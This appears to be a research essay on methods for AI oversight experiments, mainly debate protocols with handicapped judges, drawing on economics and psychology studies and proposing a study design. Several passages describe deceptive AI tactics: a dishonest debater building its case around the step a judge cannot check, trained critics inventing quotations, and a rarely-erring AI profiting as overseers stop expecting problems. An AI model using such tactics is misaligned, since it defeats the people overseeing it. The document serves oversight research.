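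The way researchers choose questions can change how overconfident people appear. In one study, people answered questions about randomly drawn pairs of German cities. They were right 71.7% of the time, and their average confidence was 70.8%. On a set of questions that the researchers had not drawn at random, people were right 52.9% of the time, and their average confidence was 66.7%. The second set was also harder, which some critics thought explained the result. However, a later review of 130 data sets found that overconfidence was close to zero with representative questions and pronounced with selected ones, even after allowing for difficulty.

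Hindsight bias, the tendency to believe afterwards that one would have known the answer, also shrank in one experiment when the questions were representative rather than selected. Fourteen of 20 participants were more accurate in hindsight than in foresight with selected questions, compared with only three of 20 with representative questions.

The evidence is weaker for how people combine several pieces of information. Dhami and colleagues found nine studies that compared representative with unrepresentative cases, and six reported differences. In one, livestock experts seemed to use nine to 11 features when they rated pigs described on paper, but fewer than three when they rated photographs of real pigs. There were only eight photographs, though, so the analysis could hardly have detected reliance on many features. Hoffrage, one of Dhami's co-authors, also helped develop the theory that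 the overconfidence results support, so the reviewers weren't neutral.

Oversight experiments rarely use questions drawn at random from the work people want to oversee. Khan and colleagues, for example, kept only questions that most hurried readers got wrong. This probably selects questions on which the obvious clue misleads, although nobody has tested this. If so, unaided judges would look worse and debate would look more useful than they would on an ordinary set of questions about the same stories.

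Assigning an AI the wrong answer half the time may also break the link between how well it argues and whether it is right, which judges normally rely on. When an AI can choose its own answer, a fluent and detailed argument is presumably more often right than a clumsy one. If the experimenter chooses the answer, judges who trust good arguments may do badly because of a habit that would serve them well elsewhere. Assigned answers could better represent a dishonest AI, so the right design depends on which kind of AI the conclusion is about.

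Sampling an AI's real work at random would not by itself fix this, because the scoring problem would exclude many of the difficult cases that matter most.

### A cooperation game at a fishing pond

Economists have studied cooperation with a game in which each player can keep some money or give it to the group. A player always earns more by keeping it, but the group earns the most if everyone gives. In the laboratory, people usually give part of their money at first and less as the game goes on. Stoop, Noussair and van Soest (2010), in *From the lab to the field*, moved this game to a trout pond in the Netherlands and found no cooperation.

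The participants were regular customers of the pond, typically men over fifty. They fished in anonymous groups of four for six 40-minute periods, and each man could catch up to two trout per period. For each trout under that limit that a man left uncaught, the other three members of his group received €2 each, or €6 in total. If nobody had caught anything, each man would have earned €72. In a survey of other customers, 18 of the 20 who named a price would have paid less than €6 to catch their first fish, so leaving a fish was usually worth more to the group than catching it was to the fisherman.

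A fisherman who catches nothing through bad luck can look as if he is cooperating. The researchers therefore ran control sessions without the payments that made leaving fish benefit the group, and also counted how often the men cast their lines. The men cast 0.63 times a minute with the payments and 0.59 times without them. Their catches were no lower with the payments either.

To find out why this result differed from the usual laboratory one, the researchers designed a series of games that fell between the field setting and the standard laboratory one. In these games, players wrote down how many virtual fish they wanted to catch. Each fish caught paid the player €1, and each fish left paid €0.50 to each of the other three group members.

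| Players | Place | What they gave up | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | University laboratory | Virtual fish | Some, declining over time |
| Fishermen | Restaurant arranged like a laboratory | Virtual fish | More than the students |
| Fishermen | At the pond, while fishing | Virtual fish | More than in the restaurant |
| Fishermen | At the pond | Real fish | None |

The people and the place both affected cooperation, but neither explains why it disappeared. Fishermen cooperated more than students, and they cooperated more at the pond than in the restaurant. They stopped cooperating only when cooperating meant they had to stop catching real fish. Observation doesn't explain the result either, because two experimenters watched every cast, which by Levitt and List's reasoning should have made the men more generous.

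It remained possible that people cooperate less when they have to give up one thing, such as fish, to provide another, such as money. In a further game, the researchers therefore made more fishing the main benefit to the group. The more trout a group left in one hour, the more it could catch in the next. A patient group could catch 20 trout over four hours, while a greedy one would use up its allowance of eight and have to leave. The men fished just as hard when few fish remained as when there were plenty.

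Stoop, Noussair and van Soest conclude that the kind of activity was responsible, and the published abstract of *From the lab to the field* gives the same explanation. They reached this conclusion by ruling out other explanations. But catching a trout, unlike writing down a number, is enjoyable, takes skill and depends on luck, and we can't tell from the study which of these made the men unwilling to stop. The samples were also small, with between four and eight groups in most conditions. Still, the contrast between the last two rows of the table is hard to dismiss, because both involve the same kind of people at the same pond.

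List cites a broader analysis that supports the same conclusion. Holzmeister and colleagues (2024) examined 86 studies of how research results vary and found that effects varied more with experimental design and statistical analysis than with the population studied.

Suppose an oversight team replaced its online judges with professional auditors and ran the experiment in the auditors' office, but still hid the text. If debate still helped, the result would look more realistic, but the judges would still be working out what a text says from excerpts. A team that had tested only the first three versions of the fishing game would have wrongly expected more cooperation at the pond than in the laboratory. The fishing study suggests, by analogy only, that we could learn little from the auditors' success about judges who have to check a proof.

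### When the seller knows what the buyer needs

A car owner usually can't tell whether the brakes need replacing, and may not be able to tell afterwards whether the mechanic replaced them. Economists call such goods and services credence goods. The buyer is in a similar position to a judge who depends on an AI's advice. Researchers have studied this position both in laboratories, where the experimenter hides from buyers what they need, and in real markets, where buyers lack local knowledge or expertise.

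Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) ran a laboratory experiment with 936 students for *The Economics of Credence Goods*. Each buyer had an even chance of needing a minor or a major treatment, but only the seller learned which. The minor treatment cost the seller 2 points and the major one cost 6. The seller set a price for each before the buyer decided whether to trade. A treatment that solved the problem was worth 10 points to the buyer, and one that didn't was worth nothing. Anyone who didn't trade received 1.6 points.

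Sellers could cheat by giving too little treatment, giving too much, or charging for the major treatment after giving the minor one. The researchers tested two protections. Under liability, the seller had to provide a treatment that solved the problem. Under verifiability, the buyer could see which treatment they had received, so the seller couldn't charge for a different one. Buyers still didn't know which treatment they had needed.

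Economic theory predicts that the market will collapse when neither protection is in place. A selfish seller will always provide the minor treatment and charge for the major one. The buyer then has an even chance of getting 10 points, worth 5 on average, so the buyer does better not to trade if the price is above 3. But at a price of 3 the seller earns only 1 point, less than the 1.6 the seller would get by not trading.

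Theory predicts that the market will work perfectly with verifiability. A seller can charge 6 for the minor treatment and 10 for the major one and earn 4 points from either, so buyers can see that the seller has no reason to cheat. Liability should work equally well because it forbids the most harmful kind of cheating.

| | Neither | Liability | Verifiability | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who traded | 45% | 82% | 50% | 82% |
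| Share of possible gains achieved | 18% | 84% | 16% | 81% |
| Too little treatment when the buyer needed the major one | 53% | Impossible | 60% | Impossible |
| Charged for the major treatment after giving the minor one | 88% | 75% | Impossible | Impossible |

Liability worked roughly as predicted, but verifiability barely helped. Only about 4% of sellers' price choices would have removed their reason to cheat. A more typical choice was 6 for the minor treatment and 8 for the major one, which earned sellers 4 points from the minor treatment and only 2 from the major. Buyers accepted such prices often enough that they earned 1.06 points on average, less than the 1.6 they could have had by staying away.

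Competition between sellers didn't make up for the lack of both liability and verifiability. It raised the share of buyers who traded from 45% to 73%, but the share of possible gains achieved was 13%, no higher than without competition. The rival sellers competed on price and couldn't expose each other's cheating, so this result doesn't test debate.

#### Taxis and computer repairs

In the field, three researchers posing as passengers took taxis in Athens, one after another, from the same stand to the same destination (Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues 2011, an early version of *What Drives Taxi Drivers*). The first named the destination in Greek. The second also said in Greek that he didn't know the city. The third said the same in English, which suggested that he didn't know the Greek fare system either. Each man carried a hidden satellite tracker, which the team used to calculate the detour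 and the correct fare.

*Don't get taken for a ride* (Balafoutas, 2013) summarises the full study of 348 rides. Drivers took the two men who seemed not to know the city on detours about twice as long as the local man's. About 20% of passengers who spoke English paid more than the correct fare for the distance driven, compared with about 5% of the others. Drivers therefore tended to cheat each passenger on whatever that passenger seemed unable to check.

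In the first 174 taxi rides, passengers dressed to look rich seemed to be cheated more. But in the published study, *What Drives Taxi Drivers*, Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues (2013) concluded that apparent income had no effect, while passengers who didn't know the fares were still about 15 percentage points more likely to get an inflated bill.

Buyers of computer repairs lack expertise, not just a map. In *Insurance coverage of customers induces dishonesty of sellers in markets*, Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2016) studied how repair shops treated customers whose insurance would pay. According to the University of Cologne's *Expensive services for insured customers*, repairs cost 80% more when the seller knew about the insurance, mainly because of unnecessary parts and inflated working time. In a survey, repair shops mostly explained the difference by insured customers caring less about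 keeping the bill down. The experiment therefore varied the customer's apparent motive to check the bill, so it can't show how much the lack of expertise contributed.

#### Which predictions held

As predicted, sellers in both the laboratory and the field exploited what buyers didn't know, and the kind of cheating depended on what paid. In the basic laboratory market, where buyers could neither choose between sellers nor recognise them, sellers gave too much treatment in at most 6% of cases, since it cost them 4 points extra and usually earned them little or nothing. In Athens, detours were profitable. Balafoutas and colleagues estimated that a minute of detour earned the driver about €0.37 after fuel, compared with €0.16 for a minute stuck in traffic. The laboratory's low rate of unnecessary treatment was therefore no reason to expect few detours, because that rate reflected how little unnecessary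 treatment paid.

Cheating was less common in the field than in the laboratory. The English-speaking passengers were roughly like laboratory buyers protected only by liability, because they could tell whether they had arrived but not whether the fare was correct. Sellers overcharged 75% of the time in the laboratory, and drivers overcharged about 20% of the time in Athens. The comparison is rough because drivers faced fare regulations and laboratory sellers did not. The theory's assumption that everybody is selfish failed in both settings. With neither protection, 27% of laboratory sellers provided the appropriate treatment in all 16 rounds, and most Athens drivers were honest.

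The taxi and repair studies didn't vary liability or verifiability, so they don't show whether the most striking laboratory result would hold in real markets. None of these experiments compared, within the same market, buyers who lack information with buyers who lack expertise. A visitor to Athens is more like a judge who can't see the story than a judge who can't follow a proof, because a map on a phone would solve most of the problem. Dulleck and colleagues mention a Swiss study that comes closer to comparing expertise. It found that an ordinary person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. But doctors' families may also differ in their health or in their attitudes to surgery.

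The most useful lesson for oversight may be that verifiability failed to help the buyers, who could see exactly what they had received but still couldn't tell what they had needed. Verified quotes might help a judge just as little when the argument is too technical for the judge to tell what the quotes prove, although this is an inference from a market with no AI in it.

The experiment also shows how a procedure that works in theory can fail because people don't play the best strategy. Sellers did not choose the prices that would have made them trustworthy. The theorems about debate also assume that debaters play well, but real debaters may not use the winning argument.

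### Hidden facts and complicated facts

In theory, players in a disclosure game treat silence as bad news, so those with information reveal almost all of it. Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in a laboratory and found that players revealed favourable numbers but often kept quiet about unfavourable ones. The players guessing the number were not suspicious enough of silence, though they improved when they repeatedly learned the true number afterwards.

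In a second experiment, the informed player had to report the number truthfully but could complicate the report by making the other player add up a long string of figures. Informed players often did this, and they benefited because the other players made systematic mistakes. The researchers suggest that some of the other players didn't realise why the report was complicated, or overestimated their ability to work out the number.

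So people can exploit others by withholding a number or by making it hard to work out, but the remedies differ. A rival can completely solve the first problem by revealing the number. If the number is already in the report, a rival has to help the other player work it out, perhaps by announcing the total or pointing out a mistake in the addition. But the players could all add, so even the complicated reports tested their time and care more than their ability. A judge who can't follow the calculation at all would have to decide whom to trust.

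A study of mock jurors by Joel Cooper, Elizabeth Bennett and Holly Sukel (1996) suggests that people may rely on an expert's credentials when testimony is complex. The jurors watched a trial in which a scientist testified about whether a chemical had caused a man's illness. A scientist with impressive credentials was more persuasive than one with modest credentials when the testimony was complex, but not when it was simple. All the jurors heard the testimony, whether complex or simple, so hiding it from them would not have reproduced this difference.

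This suggests that experiments on ability gaps should give judges something to rely on besides the argument, as real overseers would have. In most debate experiments, both sides are copies of the same model, so a judge who can't follow the arguments has no reputations to compare and may fall back on length or tone. In practice, one system might have a famous developer or a long record of being right. Such information could help or mislead a judge, depending on how well it predicts which side is right on the question at hand, and experiments with identical debaters can't test this.

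### When mistakes are rare

Most oversight experiments present about as many wrong answers as right ones. Many real overseers will see far fewer wrong answers, which changes how useful a judge's verdict is even if the judge's skill is the same.

Suppose a judge recognises 85% of bad answers and accepts 85% of good ones. If half of 10,000 answers are bad, the judge objects to 4,250 bad answers and 750 good ones, so 85% of the objections are correct. If only one answer in a hundred is bad, the judge objects to 85 of the 100 bad answers and to 1,485 of the 9,900 good ones. The share of objections that are correct is then

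85 / (85 + 1,485) ≈ 5%

The judge's overall accuracy is still 85%. Somebody who accepted every answer would score 99% but would catch no bad answers. For half the objections to be correct, the judge would have to reject fewer than one good answer in a hundred while catching 85% of the bad ones.

People also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for particular objects in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed a much larger share of the objects when these appeared in one picture in a hundred than when they appeared in half. Later studies found similar effects in professional searchers. Newly trained airport screeners missed more threats when threats were rare. Readers of mammograms missed more cancers when the cases were mixed into their ordinary work, where cancer is rare, than when they read the same cases in a set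 that was half cancers. In the mammogram study, the images and the readers' training were comparable, and the frequency of cancer was the main difference.

One reason is that people become more reluctant to report a target when they expect not to find one. A standard model of detection shows how this could affect the judge in the example. It assumes that bad answers look more suspicious than good ones on average, that suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for each, and that the judge objects to anything above a threshold. If the judge raised the threshold until they caught only 60% of bad answers, they would reject about 3.4% of good ones, with no change in their ability to tell the two apart.

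| One bad answer in 100, out of 10,000 | Original threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Bad answers caught | 85 | 60 |
| Bad answers missed | 15 | 40 |
| Good answers rejected | 1,485 | About 340 |
| Share of objections that are correct | About 5% | About 15% |

With the new threshold, the judge's objections are more trustworthy, but 40 bad answers get through instead of 15. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The original threshold may be better if every objection only leads to a second look, though even 15 missed answers may be too many if one could cause a disaster.

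Two protocols that are equally accurate in a balanced experiment could therefore perform very differently in practice. Suppose one catches 95% of bad answers and accepts 75% of good ones, while another catches 75% of bad answers and accepts 95% of good ones. Both are 85% accurate when half the answers are bad. When one in a hundred is bad, about 4% of the first protocol's objections are correct, compared with about 13% of the second's. However, the second protocol misses 25 of every 100 bad answers, while the first misses five.

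The arithmetic applies to any judge, but the change in behaviour may not. A person who has accepted 200 answers in a row expects another good one. A model that sees each answer in a fresh conversation has no basis for that expectation unless someone tells it how common mistakes are or trains it on the real mixture. Replacing human judges with models, or showing human judges a balanced set of 50 questions, could therefore hide a weakness that appears only when people do the work for weeks. A dishonest AI that rarely errs would benefit from both the arithmetic and the change in behaviour, because most objections to its work would be false alarms and its overseers would gradually stop expecting to find problems.

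## What studies of imitated impairments show

Psychologists sometimes handicap healthy people to find out why others perform badly. For example, if young adults who hear words through noise forget as many of them as older adults do, weaker hearing may partly explain why older adults forget. Like an oversight experiment with a handicapped judge, this method depends on the assumption that a capable person under an artificial limit performs like someone who really lacks the ability. Psychologists have an advantage, though, because they can often give the same task to people with the real impairment.

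### Noise and forgotten words

Murphy, Craik, Li and Schneider published one of the better-known successes in 2000. Participants heard five pairs of words, then the first word of one pair, and had to recall the second. Fifteen young and 15 older adults did this in quiet, and another 15 of each did it with a babble of twelve voices in the background. In quiet, older adults remembered the latest pairs about as well as young adults did but forgot more of the earlier ones. Li and Lindenberger (2002) report in *Relations between aging sensory/sensorimotor and cognitive functions* that young adults in noise closely resembled older adults in quiet. One explanation, proposed for a similar experiment in *How young and old adults listen to and remember speech in noise*, is that the effort of making out the words leaves less capacity for storing them.

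The resemblance weakened when researchers changed the timing of the noise. *How Age and Linguistic Competence Affect Memory for Heard Information* (Schneider, Avivi-Reich and colleagues, 2016) describes a later experiment in which the babble played only while the words did. It harmed older adults' memory but made no significant difference to young adults' memory. The researchers had adjusted the noise so that everyone could recognise about the same share of the words, so the older adults didn't do worse simply because they misheard more.

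Schneider and colleagues then gave the task to 90 students who had learned English as a second language. To make out the words over the babble, these students needed them about 5 decibels louder than young native speakers did. With that adjustment, they remembered as many words as the native speakers, while older adults still remembered fewer. The students' limited English was a real lack of skill, but on this task it acted like an information gap, because it no longer affected their recall once they could make out the words. However, the task only tested memory for single words, and the students might have done worse at following a lecture.

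Hearing may explain more of older adults' forgetting than this. Verhaegen and Poncelet (2015), in *The Effects of Aging on the Components of Auditory–Verbal Short-Term Memory*, tested people aged 45 to 84 and found no significant age differences after adjusting statistically for hearing. But hearing and memory both tend to decline with age, so this adjustment can also remove differences that have another cause.

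### Goggles and ear covers

A study of elderly people in Berlin found a close link between the senses and intelligence. Among 156 people aged 70 to 103, differences in sight and hearing accounted for 93% of the age-related variation in intelligence. Poor sight and hearing might have made the tests harder to take. Lindenberger, Scherer and Baltes (2001) checked this by giving intelligence tests to middle-aged adults who wore goggles, ear covers or both. The equipment reduced their sight and hearing, but their scores hardly fell, according to Li and Lindenberger.

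Li and Lindenberger discuss several possible reasons. The equipment may have reproduced only some of the ways sight and hearing deteriorate. The participants' minds were intact, so they may have made up for what they missed. Or changes in the ageing brain may damage both the senses and thinking, in which case goggles would imitate a symptom but not the cause.

Simulated cataracts lowered performance on cognitive tests in research cited by *Characterizing healthy samples for studies of human cognitive aging*. Researchers have also built suits that restrict sight, hearing and movement, but Vieweg and Schaefer (2020) call it an open question whether wearing one reduces young people's performance as much as ageing does.

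### Degraded speech and aphasia

The most thorough of these comparisons concerns aphasia, a language impairment caused by brain damage. Dick, Bates and colleagues (2001), in *Language Deficits, Localization, and Grammar*, gave the same 96 sentences to 56 patients and 216 students. Participants saw two animals on a screen and pressed a button to show which one was harming the other. Some sentences had the usual English word order, such as "It's the dog that is biting the cow", and others had a less common order that many patients find much harder, such as "It's the cow that the dog is biting".

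Each student heard the sentences in one of nine conditions. The 26 students whose sentences were both muffled and sped up performed much like the 30 patients with anomic aphasia, whose main difficulty is finding words. The two groups didn't differ significantly in overall accuracy (p = 0.71) or in how much worse they did on some kinds of sentence than on others (p = 0.49). The 12 patients with Broca's aphasia and the 10 with conduction aphasia were less accurate than these students, but their pattern of accuracy across the kinds of sentence didn't differ significantly from the students' pattern.

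Dick and colleagues warn that failing to find a difference is weak evidence of similarity, so they also sorted individuals by their results on each kind of sentence. Almost half of these 26 students did well on the usual word order and much worse on the less common ones, the pattern researchers associate with impaired grammar. But almost half of the patients with Broca's aphasia scored close to chance on every kind of sentence, and none of the students did. The handicap therefore imitated mild aphasia better than severe aphasia.

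Even the successful match doesn't show that the students and patients failed for the same reason. Noise, speed and muffling each produced a milder version of the pattern, and patients with damage to different parts of the brain showed the pattern too. Dick and colleagues argue that almost any strain can make uncommon word orders harder to understand. This supports their main claim that the pattern isn't evidence of damage to one special grammar area, but it also means researchers can't use the pattern to tell which handicap best represents a patient's condition.

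The psychologist David Caplan suggested that the students had misheard words and guessed that the first animal mentioned was the attacker. Dick and colleagues replied that such guessing would have made students equally bad at the two difficult kinds of sentence. Their reply isn't conclusive, because the students' accuracy on those two kinds didn't differ significantly in the condition that matched the patients.

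Asking students to remember six digits while they listened did not affect their comprehension, although the same task had made students worse at noticing grammatical mistakes in earlier experiments. So a handicap can reproduce one symptom of an impairment without reproducing another.

### Divided attention and linked memories

Older adults often recognise single words or faces fairly well but have trouble remembering which ones they saw or heard together. Some psychologists thought this was because older adults have less attention to spare. Moshe Naveh-Benjamin and colleagues tested this in 2003 and 2004 by having young adults memorise pairs while doing a second task. According to *A simulation of older adults’ associative memory deficit using structural process interference* (Oscar-Strom and Guez, 2021), divided attention lowered young adults' memory for single items and for pairs by about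 the same amount, so it didn't reproduce older adults' particular difficulty with pairs.

Oscar-Strom and Guez suspected that the second tasks had been the wrong kind. In two experiments with 34 and 32 students, they compared simple tasks with one that made students keep updating what they held in mind. The table shows the second experiment, in which students indicated where on the screen a digit had appeared (the simple task) or judged whether the last three digits had all been odd (the updating task). The memory scores are the percentage of old items recognised minus the percentage of new items mistaken for old ones, so guessing gives a score of zero.

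| Second task | Single words: full attention | Single words: divided | Pairs: full attention | Pairs: divided | Average fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating digits | 62 | 44 | 51 | 27 | 21 |
| Updating digits | 54 | 47 | 43 | 14 | 18 |

On average, the two tasks impaired memory almost equally. But the updating task mostly affected memory for pairs, as old age does, while the digit-locating task affected both kinds of memory. The evidence that the tasks produced different patterns is weak, because the difference wasn't significant in either experiment (p = 0.15 and p = 0.12). The researchers also didn't test any older adults, and relied on earlier studies for the pattern they were trying to imitate.

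Other results conflict. According to *A case for characterizing declarative memory commission errors in healthy aging* (2025), one study found the difficulty with pairs in young adults whose attention was divided, but several others didn't. The choice of second task may explain part of the disagreement, but small samples could also produce it.

### Matching scores and matching errors

Researchers can usually adjust a handicap's strength, for instance by changing the noise level or the difficulty of a second task. Almost any handicap that lowers performance can be made strong enough to bring a group's average down to a chosen level, so a matching average may show only that the researcher chose the right strength. Adjusting a single handicap to match results on several tasks at once is much harder, unless the handicap affects those tasks in roughly the same proportions as the real impairment.

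*He was the one with the gun!* (2022) compared how well 43 older adults and 29 young adults with divided attention remembered faces and the objects shown with them. The young adults did worse overall, so dividing their attention was more than enough to bring their score down to the older adults' level. Yet the older adults still had the larger difficulty with pairs (p = 0.03). Dividing the young adults' attention less would have brought the overall scores closer together, but probably without reproducing that difficulty.

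The kind of mistake can also help distinguish a specific problem from general strain. *Advances in experimental psychopatholinguistics* (2013) describes an experiment in which healthy people had to avoid certain words while speaking, to imitate trouble finding words. They corrected their word choices more often, but they didn't say "er" or "um" more often, though general difficulty might be expected to cause that. Counting hesitations and corrections together would have hidden this difference.

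Even matching patterns don't prove a shared cause, as the aphasia study shows. A pattern is most informative when only some handicaps produce it. Worse performance on hard questions than on easy ones, for example, is very weak evidence of a shared cause, because nearly every handicap has that effect.

By this standard, the errors in the debate experiments are some evidence against treating a hidden text as a stand-in for weak reasoning. Faulty logic was rare among the mistakes of Khan and colleagues' judges but common in Kenton and colleagues' logic debates. However, the two experiments used different questions. Dick and colleagues avoided this problem by giving patients and students the same sentences.

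### Living with a limitation

People who have had an impairment for years may learn to work around it. Li and Lindenberger cite experiments in which older adults made better use of context than young adults when speech was very noisy. For example, if someone mishears the last word of a sentence about breakfast, the rest of the sentence can help them guess it. They also describe a study in which people talked while walking, tapping their fingers or ignoring noise. The extra tasks disrupted young adults' speech more, apparently because the older adults were already speaking more simply.

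*The effect of aging on context use and reliance on context* (2022) found that older adults benefited more than young adults from context when they repeated what they had heard, but less when they recalled it later. Their skill with context may come from a lifetime of using the language rather than from coping with poor hearing. In Schneider and colleagues' study, the older adults had larger vocabularies than the young native speakers.

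Lasting damage can also change how the brain does a task. In *The neural correlates of agrammatism* (2014), people with aphasia used brain areas beyond those healthy speakers used to produce grammatical sentences. The study suggests that other areas may have taken over some of the work, although the patients may simply have been making more effort. A student's brain has no time to reorganise in this way during an hour of listening to muffled speech.

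An artificial handicap can therefore mislead in either direction. People given the handicap keep all their other abilities, which can make the real limit seem less serious than it is, as may have happened with the goggles. They also lack practice in coping with it, which can make the limit seem more serious. If the two errors cancel out, people with the artificial limit will score the same as people with the real one, even though the two groups do the task in different ways.

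The same could be true of judges. A mathematician who can't see a proof can still notice inconsistencies in a debater's account of it that a lay person might miss. But a manager who has supervised specialists for years without understanding their work may have learned whom to trust and when to ask for a second opinion. A mathematician who goes without the text for an afternoon has had little reason to develop those habits.

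### How far the comparison reaches

These studies tested hearing, memory and the understanding of short sentences, not the evaluation of arguments, so we can't use them to estimate how much hiding a text from judges makes an experiment overstate or understate the benefit of debate. They are more useful as a warning about method, since researchers who could test the real impairment directly still found it hard to imitate.

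Most of the impairments also involved abilities that people had once had. Dick and colleagues point out that patients with aphasia often keep detailed knowledge of grammar but can't use it properly while listening. Speeding up a sentence might imitate that. It is less clear what could imitate never having learned the mathematics in a proof, because an expert can't set that knowledge aside for an experiment. The second-language students are the closest parallel, since they really lacked some of the knowledge native speakers had.

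Nobody in these experiments was trying to mislead the participants. Background noise covers words regardless of which ones the listener needs most, but a dishonest debater can build a case around the step the judge is least able to check.

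## How to check whether an artificial limit predicts a real gap

Oversight researchers could compare artificial and real limits much as Dick and colleagues did, by giving the same questions to judges with each kind of limit. Kenton and colleagues came close with their two versions of GPQA, but the versions differed in the debaters' material as well as the judges'.

### The same proofs for two kinds of judge

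Researchers could ask judges to decide whether mathematical proofs are sound, using a set in which half are sound and half contain one known error. In one arm, mathematicians see the theorem but not the proof. In the other, people who never studied mathematics at university see the whole proof. The AI systems have read the proof in both arms and can quote from it. The researchers generate each debate once and show it to judges in both arms, so that the arguments are identical. Each judge sees a given proof only once, under a protocol chosen at random.

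The main measure is a protocol's gain, the judges' accuracy with the protocol minus their unaided accuracy. The two groups should start with the same unaided accuracy, because a group that starts lower has more room to improve. Researchers can match the groups by choosing suitable proofs or letting the mathematicians see a few lines.

Matching the groups this way doesn't make them alike. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) give the example of a treatment whose effect depends on age. Suppose researchers in Los Angeles and New York haven't recorded age, only language skill, which tends to rise with age. If New Yorkers acquire the skill younger, a New Yorker will usually be younger than an equally skilled person in Los Angeles, and so may respond differently to the treatment. Unaided accuracy is a similar proxy for what a judge lacks, so judges with equal accuracy may lack different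 things. The study is meant to find out whether that difference matters.

The study would have to be large because it compares gains, and each gain is a difference between two accuracies. With 100 judgements per condition and accuracy around 60%, the margin of error on the difference between the two arms' gains is about 19 percentage points. The study would need roughly 750 judgements per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points, and more if verdicts on the same proof tend to agree.

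### Checks to run first

Before the main study, researchers should test whether a lone dishonest consultant can fool the judges in each arm. About 60 sessions per arm would estimate the success rate to within about 12 percentage points. If the consultant rarely succeeds, the researchers need harder proofs or a more convincing consultant. If it fools only the mathematicians, the judges in the two arms don't face the same risk of being deceived, and that alone may explain a difference in gains.

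High accuracy in the main study can't replace this check. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues imagine a protocol in which the AI picks its own answer and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time on a sample of school mathematics problems, so judges using this protocol would be very accurate without doing any oversight.

The next check is whether the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling sound proofs from flawed ones. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* recommends auditing this before using debate, along with whether the judge checks the critic's claims. In all five of the paper's pairs of models, the critic was better at checking answers than at producing them, but debate didn't help in two of them, so that advantage isn't enough. If the critic has no advantage over the judge, a disappointing result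 is weak evidence about debate, and the researchers should look for a stronger critic. A judge's failure to check the critic is harder to interpret. Different instructions might help a model judge. But a lay person may be unable to check a claim about a proof, and the study is about that inability, so researchers should record it and not try to remove it.

Errors should also be as common in the test as they will be in real use. Half of the proofs in this design are flawed, which is probably far too many. If researchers report verdicts on sound and flawed proofs separately, readers can recalculate accuracy for other error rates. That calculation doesn't account for judges becoming less watchful when errors are rare, so some judges in each arm should check a long series of proofs with few errors. If these judges catch a smaller share of the errors, the results from the half-flawed set still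 measure how well judges can tell sound proofs from flawed ones, but they overstate the share of errors judges would catch at work.

Finally, the AI should have been trained or selected to win. The debaters in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* were given instructions but no training in debate. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues trained critics against a restricted judge, and the critics learned to invent quotations, a tactic that instructions alone might never have produced. If researchers skip this step, a good result applies only to AI systems that haven't been strongly optimized to win. A bad result is also ambiguous, because the honest debater may have argued poorly. Training against human judges would be very expensive, so researchers would probably train against models and accept that some of the tactics won't work on people.

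### An invented example with five protocols

Suppose the study passes these checks and both groups are right 60% of the time without help. The table lists invented gains, in percentage points, for five protocols.

| Protocol | Mathematicians without the proof | Lay judges with the proof |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 6 |
| B | 14 | 7 |
| C | 9 | 1 |
| D | 3 | 2 |
| E | −2 | −4 |
| Mean | 8.8 | 2.4 |

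Whether the hidden proof was a good stand-in depends on which of the four claims from the start the researchers meant to test. It did not predict accuracy well. Protocol A brought the mathematicians to 80% but the lay judges to only 66%, and the predictions for the five protocols were off by 6.4 points on average. It did correctly predict whether each of the five protocols would help. It wrongly predicted that A would be the best protocol, but B was better by only one point. Somebody would have to read the wrong decisions to find out whether the two groups made the same kinds of mistakes.

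A researcher who chose the claim after seeing the table could therefore report either success or failure. To prevent this, researchers should write down beforehand which claim they are testing and how close a prediction has to be to count as a success.

The rank correlation of 0.8 between the two columns is weak evidence because there are only five protocols. Of the 120 ways to order them, 16 give a correlation of at least 0.8 in one direction or the other, so a result this strong would arise by chance about 13% of the time. With five protocols, only a perfect match or a perfect reversal would pass the usual 5% threshold. With ten, a correlation of about 0.8 would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. The match between the columns on which protocols help is also weak evidence, because only one protocol does harm in each column, and it would be the same protocol by chance one time in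 five.

The lay judges' gains are also close together. Even with 750 judgements per condition, each gain has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the study couldn't show whether A or B helps more, or that C and D help at all.

A discount might make the predicted sizes more accurate. If the researchers multiply each of the mathematicians' gains by 2.4/8.8, or about 0.27, the average error falls from 6.4 points to about 2. But they would have calculated the discount from the same results it is supposed to predict, so they would have to test it on new protocols or new proofs before relying on it.

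### Adjusting for a different mix of cases

Sometimes a result fails to carry over only because the new setting has a different mix of cases, and researchers can correct for that by reweighting. In another of Pearl and Bareinboim's examples, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to know the treatment's effect in New York, where people are older on average. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, then

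effect in New York = Σ (effect at age z in Los Angeles) × (share of New Yorkers aged z)

The sum runs over all ages. The same calculation works for debate. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that debate raises accuracy by 20 points on proofs where the judge would overlook something but understand it once shown, and by 2 points on all other proofs. If the first kind makes up 60% of the experiment, the average gain is 12.8 points. If it makes up 40% of the proofs in real use, the gain there should be

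0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 2 = 9.2 points

Researchers have to sort the cases by something the protocol doesn't affect. Pearl and Bareinboim show that the formula is wrong if the treatment changes z. Sorting cases by how confident the judge felt after the debate, for example, would be a mistake.

A more serious problem arises when the experiment contains no cases of some kind. Suppose that in half of real cases, the judge looks straight at a flaw and doesn't recognise it. An experiment with mathematicians who can't see the proof will include hardly any such cases, because a mathematician usually recognises the flaw once someone quotes it. If debate's gain in these cases is e, and the other half have the mix just described, the overall gain is

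0.5 × 9.2 + 0.5 × e = 4.6 + 0.5e

The experiment gives the 9.2 but no information about e. If e is zero, the true gain is half what the researchers would predict.

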